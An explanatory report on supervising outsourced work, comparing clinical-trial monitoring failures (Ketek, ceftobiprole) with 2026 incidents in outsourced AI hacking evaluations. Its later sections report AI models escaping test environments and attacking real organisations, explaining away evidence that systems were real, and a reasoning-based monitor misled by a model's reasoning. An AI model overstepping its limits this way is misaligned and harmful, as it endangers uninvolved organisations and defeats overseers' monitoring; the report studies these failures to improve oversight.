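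Evaluators depend on the developer for access, and without enough of it they may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate a harmless one. Contingent compensation is pay that depends on what the evaluator finds, and OpenAI's policy already rules it out for the company's own evaluators. Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest, such as shares in the developer, stays out of the evaluation. US drug rules are less strict about money, requiring investigators to disclose payments tied to the result and leaving the FDA to decide whether it can trust the data.

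An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope for another contract. An evaluator could also meet conditions on access and conflicts of interest without knowing much about, say, hospital medicine. The developer, or anyone else who relies on the report, still has to ask who did the work and whether they had tested similar systems before.

A California law passed in September 2026 addresses more of this problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that an organisation can earn a state designation as an independent verification organisation if it shows "expertise, independence, and documented methods". However, developers do not have to hire one. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have yearly audits by qualified professionals, but those audits would cover catastrophic risks, not whether a summary leaves out an allergy.

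Better access can also bring new pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. That should help with the first of AEF-1's subjects, but the companies still control the terms, and Kalkar and colleagues note that there have already been tensions over publishing the findings.

AEF-1 only partly suits deployers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies it to a range of evaluation projects and finds the fit imperfect in some cases, because AEF-1 was designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems. A hospital could adopt the conditions on access and recusal almost unchanged. The condition on pay would need rewriting, since a hospital is more likely to receive a discount or free use of the product than a fee. A discount that ends when the hospital reports a serious fault works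 much like pay that depends on the findings.

### Learning to test and pooling the work

Deployers may be new to testing. If so, the poor figures will improve as hospitals and employers gain experience, and a developer that insisted on strict checks would exclude organisations that could have learned with practice. The US survey gives this argument some support, as the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in one year. In England, one fully compliant trust had 50 tools in use, so the paperwork is manageable for more than a handful of products.

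But the American improvement was uneven. The share of hospitals checking most of their models for bias rose from 46% to 62% among those that belong to a larger system, but only from 30% to 31% among independent hospitals. The share of independent hospitals checking most of their models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%, which may be chance. In a University of Minnesota research brief, Nong observes that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals with higher profit margins were also more likely to report local testing. Hospitals with nobody to do the testing don't seem to start just because time has passed.

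Pooling resources is a better option for small deployers. The 20 hospitals could share a testing team, as hospitals that belong to a health system in effect already do, along with test cases and a list of faults. Oskrochi and colleagues want NHS organisations to share their assessments and warn one another quickly about incidents. New York's rules let an employer use data pooled from several employers that use the same tool, if it contributes its own. Clinics that pool their data can also detect harms too rare for one clinic to notice.

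But pooled results can hide a local failure. If the assistant reports allergies correctly in every summary at 19 hospitals but in only 40% at a twentieth, and the hospitals are the same size, the average is still 97%. Similarly, Epic's data from three health systems did not predict how its sepsis model would perform in Michigan. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding from one setting should not transfer automatically to another, and England's rule that each organisation must write its own assessment follows the same reasoning.

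The hospitals could therefore share the expertise and the expensive tests, and still run a small test at each site with local notes and staff. Their agreement should name who is responsible for each part, including any test of a hospital's own record system.

A hospital that fails the checks could still use the assistant if it gets help with testing. In a clinical trial, the sponsor can train a weak site or send extra staff. A developer could do the same for a hospital, or pay the shared team to test there. This would cost more per patient at a small rural hospital than at a large one, so a developer may prefer to skip it or charge for it. Either choice would leave the hospitals that most need help without it, which is an argument for public funding of shared testing teams.

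The developer should not count a hospital's experience as evidence of safety until someone competent has tested the assistant there. If 12 of the 20 hospitals pass the checks, the developer has test results from only 12, even if all 20 have signed the agreement and reported no problems.

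## Supervising a contractor while the trial runs

A hospital that passed every check before a trial can still run it badly. Its best nurse may leave, or it may recruit patients faster than it can look after them. The sponsor has to keep checking on the hospital, usually through monitors who work for a CRO, so it has to supervise the monitors too.

### How a sponsor watches a trial it does not run

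On a site visit, a monitor checks the data the hospital has sent to the sponsor against the patients' medical records, a task known as source data verification. The monitor also reads the consent forms and counts the leftover drug.

Comparing documents is a good way to find honest mistakes but a poor way to find fraud, because someone who invents a patient can invent the medical record too. Physical evidence is harder to fake. FDA Law Blog's *When the Math Isn't Mathin'* (2026) describes an investigator who recorded that patients had used their drug kits. During a remote visit to close the site, the sponsor learned that the kits had been returned with their seals intact, and it left the site's data out of its analyses.

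The sponsor or the CRO can also compare the data from all the hospitals to find odd patterns. In the blood pressure trial, one hospital might report no side effects, or readings that nearly always end in zero. A monitor reading one file at a time could easily miss this, while a computer can check for it every night. But the readings may end in zero only because the nurses round them, so somebody still has to phone the hospital to find out.

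An audit checks whether the monitoring works. CenterWatch, which covers the clinical research industry, recommends that the sponsor send a senior employee on an early visit with the CRO's monitor to judge how well the monitor handles serious side effects and departures from the protocol. It also recommends an early audit, before a problem has affected all the data, and another midway to see whether earlier corrections worked. If many of the CRO's staff leave the study, the sponsor should audit the CRO again.

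The trial also needs an escalation rule so that problems reach someone who can act on them. For the blood pressure drug, a monitor who finds a double dose might have to phone the CRO's doctor the same day and the sponsor the next day. The sponsor would then have to decide within a week whether to stop supplying that hospital.

Sponsors put these arrangements in writing, partly for inspectors. Clinical Research News' *Are You Ready for Vendor Oversight Scrutiny?* (2012) recommends an "Oversight Plan" that the sponsor and CRO discuss when they negotiate the contract and keep for later inspections. The sponsor then has to follow the plan. The FDA's summary of its 2021 inspections of sponsors lists failures to follow monitoring plans, such as analysing side effects and protocol deviations late. A file of signed visit reports proves only that the visits took place, so someone at the sponsor also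 has to read the reports and act on them.

### Checking every record or a sample

A sponsor can have monitors verify every entry for every patient. The blood pressure trial has 100 patients at each of 20 hospitals, so at two hours per file this would take 4,000 hours. Monitors would spend much of that time on details that hardly affect the result, such as a patient's height.

Checking a sample of patient files costs less than checking them all, but it can miss errors. Suppose a hospital gives five of its 100 patients the wrong dose. A monitor who checks 20 files at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all five. In one real study, monitoring failed to catch an investigator giving four participants the wrong dose, according to an FDA letter reproduced by UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas.

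Risk-based monitoring is a compromise in which the sponsor decides in advance which errors could hurt a patient or change the result, and focuses on those. The sponsor might check every consent form, every dose and every serious side effect, but only a fifth of everything else, and check more wherever the centrally reviewed data look unusual. The European Medicines Agency describes a similar range for investigators supervising others' work, from direct supervision to a review of the records, depending on the risk to patients and the importance of the data.

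Checking selected records is usually a better use of money than checking everything, particularly since full checking wouldn't expose a well-forged file. But the sponsor must revise the plan when the trial changes.

Supervision may fail because nobody saw the warning sign, because someone saw it but did not pass it on, because the person who received the warning did not act, or because nobody had the task of looking for that kind of problem. More site visits would help in the first case but would do little if the sponsor had already received the warning.

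### Ketek Study 3014

In 2001 and 2002 the drug company Aventis tested its antibiotic Ketek in ordinary medical practice. It planned to recruit 24,000 patients with respiratory infections, mainly to collect safety data, and hired a CRO, PPD, to monitor the doctors. The fullest account of what went wrong at one site is FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007), sent on 23 October to Sanofi-Aventis, the company Aventis became through a merger.

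Anne Kirkman Campbell practised alone in rural Alabama and had never run an FDA-regulated study. She enrolled 407 patients in three months. The protocol recommended no more than 50 per site, and she already had 65 when PPD first visited on 29 November 2001. Four days later, Aventis told PPD that sites could enrol up to 500, but Aventis did not adequately adjust the monitoring.

On that first visit, PPD's monitors noticed that the study coordinator had dated consent forms on behalf of several patients and the doctor. In January, an auditor from Aventis found more problems with consent and said that the practice did not know which side effects it had to report. By then Kirkman Campbell had enrolled 327 patients.

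PPD returned in February, after she had enrolled all 407, and found much more:

- On many days she had enrolled 10 to 15 or more patients between a few seconds and a minute apart. Most of the rapid enrolments had happened while the office was closed for lunch.
- The blood results were so alike that PPD suggested they might come from a single sample.
- One patient's signature on a consent form seemed to be in the coordinator's handwriting.
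- The practice had reported very few side effects. PPD soon worked out that it had reported none for the first 360 patients.

PPD told Aventis and asked for a conference call, which took place on 4 March 2002. The resulting plan was to have an Aventis statistician examine the blood results and to ask Kirkman Campbell to explain most of the rest.

The statistician first meant to calculate how likely the matching results were to occur by chance, but could not decide what should count as a match, so he compared her results with those of the two other sites with the most patients. Results from the same day were more alike than he expected at both her practice and site 096, so he concluded that a "systematic pattern" at her practice was unlikely. This was poor reasoning, because site 096 might have had the same problem. PPD separately compared her results with those of nine other busy sites and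 noticed site 096 too. The FDA found no evidence that Aventis looked into it further.

The other checks were not much better. The statistician checked whether birth dates ended in 0 or 5 suspiciously often, as invented dates tend to, and found that they did not. But this check would have missed details copied from real people who never took part. Aventis's auditors did not examine the suspect signature until October. They decided it was not a forgery, partly because it looked so different from the patient's other signature that nobody seemed to have tried to match them.

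Meanwhile, Kirkman Campbell refused to discuss the problems by phone. The monitoring plan required checks on 25% of patients, or about 102 of hers, but PPD and Aventis had checked 49 by the March call. PPD's next visit was in April, after every patient had finished. That visit produced at least 89 "memos to file", notes that record a departure from the rules. An Aventis manager told the FDA that the memos were a way of training the investigator, but conceded that training her had little value once the study was over. In July, PPD gave up trying to resolve the remaining issues, and Aventis sent the study's results to the FDA.

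FDA inspectors visited in October 2002 and suspected that some patients did not exist. Kirkman Campbell pleaded guilty to mail fraud over one fictitious patient and received 57 months in prison. She also had to pay a $557,251 fine and reimburse Aventis $925,774, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007). The FDA inspected eight of the study's sites and considered the data from four unreliable.

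### Where the warning was lost

The main failure was that Aventis did not act adequately on the warnings it received. PPD had passed on the most serious signs within weeks of its February visit. It may not have passed on its finding about site 096, which appears in an internal PPD email, but Aventis's own statistician had already noticed the same thing.

PPD and Aventis also saw some of the signs too late. PPD made only one monitoring visit while Kirkman Campbell was enrolling patients. Doctors enrolled patients through an automated phone system, so checking the enrolment times each week would probably have exposed the lunchtime entries before Christmas.

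Some of the work may not have been assigned to anyone. Nobody adequately revised the monitoring when the patient limit rose from 50 to 500. The plan relied mostly on questioning the person with the most reason to lie, and in the FDA's account, no one at either company was responsible for checking whether the patients were real.

Aventis did not need proof of fraud to act, because the faulty consent forms alone were enough to trigger a sponsor's duty to secure compliance or drop the investigator. In its defence, a study with more than 1,800 sites will produce plenty of odd data, most of it innocent, and the company did send an auditor, hold the call and have a statistician look at the data.

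Aventis, the sponsor, had hired PPD to make the monitoring visits. The FDA noted that PPD had not followed up adequately on the discrepancies, but it addressed its findings to Aventis and held that Aventis "retains responsibility for ensuring proper monitoring". This supports the view that a sponsor remains bound after hiring a CRO, though not conclusively, because the letter does not describe any written transfer of duties and Aventis had done some of the monitoring itself.

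A Sanofi-Aventis spokesman told Outsourcing-Pharma that the company had conducted the study in good faith. FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial* reports that the company also said the FDA had not relied on Study 3014 when it approved the drug. But the agency had presented data from the study to its outside advisers, most of whom voted for approval partly on that basis.

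Congress was also interested in what the sponsor knew. The record of a February 2008 hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, includes a chart headed "Dr. Kirkman-Campbell Site, What Aventis Knew". According to CenterWatch's *Ketek Hearing Winners and Losers*, PPD received the least criticism and, apart from the FDA itself, the head of the ethics board that had overseen the study received the harshest.

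### The ceftobiprole trials

In the Ketek study, the FDA wrote to the sponsor but not the CRO. Two years later, it wrote to both the sponsor and the CRO about testing of ceftobiprole, an antibiotic for serious skin infections that the Swiss company Basilea licensed to Johnson & Johnson (J&J) in 2005. ICON, an Irish CRO, managed two trials of the drug between 2004 and 2006. Pink Sheet's *J&J-Sponsored Antibiotic Trial Cited In Second Warning Letter* dates the FDA's letter to J&J to 10 August 2009 and its letter to ICON to 27 November.

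The FDA blacked out parts of both letters before publishing them. Center for Health Journalism's *Drug maker bends space-time continuum!* (2009) describes the 18 pages sent to J&J. Staff had recorded giving the drug to two patients in different places at exactly the same time. They had also used single-dose vials for several patients, or for one patient on different days. Nine patients should have received treatment on the same day, but some waited as long as 11 days, which the FDA said put them at greater risk of sepsis and death.

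GEN's *FDA Raps J&J's Knuckles over Clinical Trials of Ceftobiprole Antibiotic* lists four failures by J&J that match the four in the letter about Ketek. Pharmafile's *ICON sees revenues rise in 2009* (2010) mentions two of the same failures when describing ICON's letter.

| Duty the FDA found unmet | Aventis | J&J | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure proper monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ensure the trial follows its plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
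| Make investigators comply | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Choose qualified investigators | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

The FDA therefore held both J&J and ICON responsible for monitoring the same drug's trials. Hiring a CRO did not protect the sponsor, at least in practice. But the published accounts do not show which duties ICON had accepted in writing, so J&J may have kept some of the monitoring duties.

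In most of the known failures here, the monitors missed signs of a problem. According to Pink Sheet, the FDA complained that monitors had failed to notice the simultaneous doses "on multiple occasions". Sorting the dosing records by time would have revealed them without a hospital visit.

J&J may also have failed to act on problems it knew about. The duty to make investigators comply applies once a sponsor has discovered a violation, so the FDA presumably believed J&J had discovered some. It is unclear whether ICON's monitors saw other problems and did not report them.

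A task was most likely to be left with nobody responsible for it during the handover between the two drug companies. A J&J spokesman told Pink Sheet that Basilea had hired ICON. PharmaTimes' *ICON gets FDA warning over antibiotic study management* (2009) cites reports that J&J had hired it, but the spokesman's version fits the dates better, since the work began in 2004 and J&J took over in February 2005. If so, J&J inherited a contractor it had not chosen and months of monitoring it had not supervised. A sponsor in that position should audit the earlier work at once, but no published account establishes whether J&J did.

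J&J's spokesman said that the company had audited the trial and given the FDA the results, and that the problems in the warning letters were unrelated to the FDA's refusal to approve the drug in November 2008. The claim that they were unrelated is hard to reconcile with PharmaTimes's report that the FDA, in its 2008 decision, cited J&J's failure to ensure proper monitoring and requested a new audit plan to deal with deficient monitoring by the CRO. ICON said it would cooperate. Pharmafile reports that ICON's chief executive later told investors the company was reviewing its quality processes and would spend significantly on them in 2010.

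Basilea had already begun arbitration against J&J in February 2009, seeking damages and missed payments over the delays. The blog post *Basilea Vindicated* (2009) called the FDA's letter useful evidence for that claim. The FDA approved ceftobiprole only in April 2024, after Basilea filed a new application.

Applied Clinical Trials' *Ominous Clouds Over Outsourcing* calls ICON's letter the first the FDA had sent to a CRO over duties a sponsor had delegated. It probably wasn't, since FindLaw's *Increased FDA Scrutiny of Clinical Investigators May Signal Trouble for Researchers* reports that CROs received warning letters about inadequate monitoring in 1999. Such letters are still unusual. HLC's *FDA BIMO inspection trends* counts ten warning letters from the FDA's research inspections in 2025, all to investigators. Ketek and ceftobiprole therefore show how supervision can fail, but not how often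 it does.

### Supervising a hospital's test of an AI system

Unlike Aventis, the developer of the note-summarising assistant can see much of the test as it happens, if the assistant runs on the developer's computers. The developer can learn from its logs which version each hospital is using, how many summaries the hospital requests and whether anyone has changed the settings. If physicians also use the developer's software to record their comparisons of summaries with full files, the developer can see when they record each one. Forty comparisons recorded 20 seconds apart would be as suspicious as Kirkman Campbell's lunchtime patients, because nobody can read a full file in 20 seconds.

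The developer can repeat its planted-error check while the test runs by adding a few invented patient files to the physicians' review pile. The hospital should agree to this beforehand, and the invented files must stay out of the live ward records. An employee of the developer could also sit with the reviewers for an afternoon early in the test, as a sponsor's employee may accompany a contract research organisation's monitor in a clinical trial.

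A serious omission should be reported to the outside safety panel and the developer at the same time. If only the developer is told, the warning stays with a company that wants the test to succeed, as PPD's warnings stayed with Aventis. The agreement should also set a deadline for deciding whether to stop the test, and require the hospital to stop using the assistant if nobody has decided by then.

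Privacy law and medical confidentiality may prevent the developer from seeing the patient notes, so it may learn that a physician marked a summary as incomplete but be unable to find out why. The hospital could remove names and dates before sharing the file, but that can also remove evidence of the mistake. For example, if the summary lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last year, the developer may not be able to spot the mistake without the dates.

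Drug trials deal with this partly through consent. The European Medicines Agency advises that consent materials should describe who will have access to a participant's personal information, including health records. The hospital group could ask patients to let a named reviewer from outside the hospital read their files. Penda had consent to use patients' data for research in most of the eligible visits in its first study, but consent would be harder to get on a night ward where some patients are confused or unconscious. Their notes may also be the longest and hardest to summarise.

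Hospital staff have privacy interests too. Doctors may reasonably object to a software company timing their work, though the hospital could replace their names with codes. A hospital that expects a lawsuit may refuse to share its investigation of an injury, even with the patient's details removed. A bank testing the applicant-ranking tool might also be unwilling to reveal how it makes its final hiring decisions.

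It is harder for the hospital to justify withholding version numbers and the total number of files reviewed, which reveal nothing about any patient, so it should agree to provide them before the test starts. For anything the developer is not allowed to see, the agreement should name someone who can look, such as a physician from another hospital who reads the files on the hospital's own computers and reports only the errors. If the hospital refuses that too, the developer can confirm that a test took place but not that the assistant passed, and the developer should tell the next buyer this.

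## The 2026 incidents in outsourced AI evaluations

A developer can have full records of an outside test and still not know what happened in it. In 2026, Anthropic had transcripts of its Claude models' actions in tests that Irregular, one of its evaluators, had built, but for about six months neither company noticed that some of the models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

The tests measured hacking ability. In such a test, a model has to find hidden data on a simulated computer network. The developer usually switches off some safeguards first, to see what the model can do without them. That is safe only if somebody makes sure the model can't reach anything outside the simulation.

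### What Anthropic and Irregular each believed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment were connected to the internet.

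Anthropic also gives a slightly different explanation, calling the connection a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. The fault would lie in the companies' agreement if Irregular had thought that Anthropic wanted the connection, but in the checking if both believed the environment was sealed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an August blog post, supports the second explanation by calling the access unintentional. But Irregular also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". In either case, carefully checking the connection before the tests began would probably have exposed the mistake.

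Anthropic checked its own tests for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

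That search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which is the earliest known. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer, in a set of internet-connected runs that it had overlooked. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

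The three incidents found in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Before then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. Even if it had read a random tenth of them, it would have had about a 50% chance of missing all six runs.

### One evaluator with several customers

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models reached a real website because of a similar misconfiguration, and that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test with Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems.

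Meta and Anthropic described Irregular's part differently. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic listed precautions that both it and Irregular could have taken, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was committing to make repairs, not admitting legal liability, but its statement is more useful than Meta's, which leaves open what Meta had done to check the environment. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised much the same concern in a letter about Meta's own safeguards.

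When several developers use one evaluator, a single mistake can affect all of them. Irregular invented a company for one of its tests without realising that a real organisation's web address matched the name. It normally checks for such matches, but it missed this one. Models from several customers then targeted the real organisation, which had no part in any of the tests.

Passing results from three developers may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because all three could depend on the same faulty setup. But a shared evaluator can warn every customer as soon as one finds a problem, and Irregular warned OpenAI fairly quickly. However, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected. It may have owed those clients confidentiality, but each developer can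 search only its own transcripts, so none could answer that question for the others.

Irregular's post traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and argued that the various disclosures were not separate incidents. Anthropic, however, had described three incidents in three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not make several incidents one incident. He also criticised the post for omitting dates and the names of people responsible for the corrections, and concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

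Irregular gave reasons why the problem was hard to spot. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Records of a hacking test are also full of suspicious activity, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can include thousands of simulations. If its customers set those deadlines, they share responsibility for rushed checking, as a drug trial sponsor does when it underfunds monitoring.

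### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in the same month. It had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker could, according to its *Incident Report*. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

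Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside the test.

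About one in 12 of the institute's runs went wrong, a far higher proportion than in Anthropic's search. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the institute knew that all its runs were connected, whereas Anthropic searched every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access.

The institute's instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat going outside the limits as the only way to complete the task. The institute thinks the mistake may have contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because models also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

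As a public body, the institute had no product to sell and no developer's contract to protect, which may help explain why it published its numbers, dates and model names within a week of discovering the problem. Being a public body did not prevent the incident. The institute set the conditions and was also the main judge of their safety, so nobody else was clearly responsible for telling it that its old assumptions no longer held.

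### Who was responsible at each stage

In the Irregular tests, each company controlled part of the risk. Irregular provided the network, while Anthropic supplied the model, decided which safeguards to remove and told the model it had no internet access. A sealed network would have kept the model from reaching real systems. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its publicly released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Someone needed to check the model and the network together, and neither company did so properly.

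Neither company watched the tests closely enough while they were running. The sponsor of the Ketek study received warnings and did too little about them, but here there was no warning until Anthropic searched its records. At the institute, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and helped stop every run within about an hour. But the first actions had taken place up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test.

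By 9 September, Anthropic had notified all the organisations that its own models had affected. It is less clear who did this for the other developers. OpenAI and Irregular both wrote that the affected parties had been notified, but neither said who had notified them. The Record mistakenly reported that Irregular's post did not mention notification. The institute informed GitHub, the software-sharing site that its models had used, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

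The institute told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August, six days after finding it and one day before publishing. The delay probably did little damage, because the institute had already stopped its own tests by then. But if another evaluator had been running the same model under similar conditions, OpenAI would not have known to warn it.

Anthropic, Irregular and the institute each began by investigating themselves. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had reasoned that the real systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

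This revision changes who has to answer for the incidents, because Irregular shares responsibility for an unsealed network, but Anthropic trained the models. In simulated versions of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behaviour, but evaluators have little reason, on these results, to rely on a newer model to stop itself.

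The institute's investigators also found problems with the model when they replicated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems. These findings don't excuse the institute's open connection. The institute itself wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

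Anthropic has also brought in METR, another evaluator, to investigate the four Irregular incidents independently. Their agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which they can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026. The institute announced in August that it also intended to have METR review its own incident, but the two were still working out the scope.

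In October, METR published a separate paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of a report on Anthropic's models rather than the incidents. The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, but such a right would be a serious weakness in an investigation of the company's own mistakes. METR expects different terms in future work.

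### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, which have since resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out practices that the company has asked testers to commit to and also follows internally. The practices cover every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced safeguards against hacking, and apply in full when the organisation uses its own test environment or software.

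| Condition | Earlier gap |
|---|---|
| Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation | Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that the environment was sealed |
| Have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision | OpenAI's models had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Some models could not reach their intended targets and looked elsewhere |
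| Tell the model what it may and may not do | Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look |
| Monitor each run live, and end it if the model breaks the limits | Neither Irregular's tests nor the institute's had adequate live monitoring |

As part of the fourth condition, Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change is sensible because, if someone connects the machine by mistake, the second sentence becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. The first is still a clear instruction, although the model might ignore it.

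Testers can still ask for internet access when a test needs it. Anthropic will then work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its limits. This process would have required a discussion about the institute's test before it began.

Live monitoring may also fail if it relies too heavily on the model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's condition therefore sensibly covers network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

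The biggest weakness is that the tester performs most of the checks. In July, Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers, but the published conditions neither require a tester to send proof that the network is sealed nor give Anthropic a right to inspect it. Anthropic could therefore again wrongly assume that a tester had checked the connection. The tester could send Anthropic the result of a connection test before each set of runs, which would take very little effort.

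The conditions also omit what should happen after an accident, including who informs the people affected and who warns the evaluator's other customers. They don't require testers to check invented company names, though Irregular now plans to recheck its names before each run. OpenAI promised in August to review its own arrangements with outside testers, including stop conditions and incident notification.

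### What remains voluntary

Anthropic can refuse to supply an unreleased Claude model, so an evaluator that wants one has a strong reason to accept its conditions. But Anthropic can relax those conditions, and other developers do not have to adopt them. Irregular could end up sealing its network for one customer and following looser rules for the next. The developers would do better to agree on a minimum standard, particularly as they share suppliers.

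Governments have so far offered advice on running these tests rather than binding rules. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. These include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence and verifying that the environment is secure before restarting. The document also recommends that, after an incident, organisations coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These post-incident practices cover much of what Anthropic's conditions leave out.

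UK AISI is helping to develop technical standards but, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Its improvements to its own tests were also voluntary. It paused its highest-risk tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. It had made these changes by 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and then resumed most of its testing.

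General laws on computer misuse or data protection may still impose some duties after an incident. But those laws were not written to settle who checks a test environment, and an organisation can't report a break-in it never discovers.

### Early access for deployers

Irregular and the institute were evaluators, so their experience applies only partly to a deployer that receives a model early. An evaluator runs the same attack many times on an artificial network, whereas a hospital or bank is more likely to use the model a few times on systems it depends on.

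Anthropic's conditions do not apply to customers whose models have the normal safeguards. However, some early-access partners use models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic is developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. The American agencies note that their practices may apply to deployers.

Isolation is the hardest condition to carry over. A hospital that uses an early-access model to look for security flaws in its record system could start with a copy, but the copy might lack the flaw, so the hospital may have to connect the model to the real system. Clear limits then matter more. If the records connect to an outside laboratory, the hospital knows this and the developer probably doesn't, so the hospital should list the laboratory's systems as off limits before the model starts.

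Deployers and developers could also repeat the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular with a more ordinary product. The developer of the note-summarising assistant might believe that a hospital is testing it on copied files, while the hospital has connected it to the live record system. A bad summary could then enter a real patient's file. To prevent this, staff from both organisations should check the connection together before the test. They could enter an invented patient in the test system and confirm that the name does not appear on any ward.

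Live monitoring is useful for deployers too, but a small hospital can't have someone watching a screen all night. The developer could watch its own logs instead, if the hospital has told it which actions are allowed.

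## Reporting harm and keeping the records

The first person to see a drug or an AI system hurt someone usually can't fix the cause, and the people who could may work for another organisation. US drug rules specify who must report harm to whom, and how quickly. AI laws now set deadlines too, but they allow many more events to go unreported.

### One death in a drug trial

Suppose a patient in the blood pressure trial dies of liver failure at one of the twenty hospitals. The sponsor's written information about the drug mentions only raised liver enzymes, a much milder sign of liver trouble.

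Under 21 CFR 312.64, as reproduced by FindLaw, an investigator must immediately report any serious adverse event to the sponsor, "whether or not considered drug related". If a patient dies, the investigator must report the death even if they think the patient's drinking caused it.

eCFR's *§ 312.32 IND safety reporting* requires the sponsor to decide whether the event was unexpected and whether there is evidence that the drug caused it. Liver failure is unexpected here because it is far worse than anything in the written information. One case can be enough evidence if the injury is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, and the rule gives liver injury as an example.

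Because the patient died, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven calendar days of first receiving the information. Within 15 calendar days of deciding that the event qualifies, it must also send a safety report to the FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug. The report must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. The other 19 hospitals therefore learn of the death even if none of their patients is ill.

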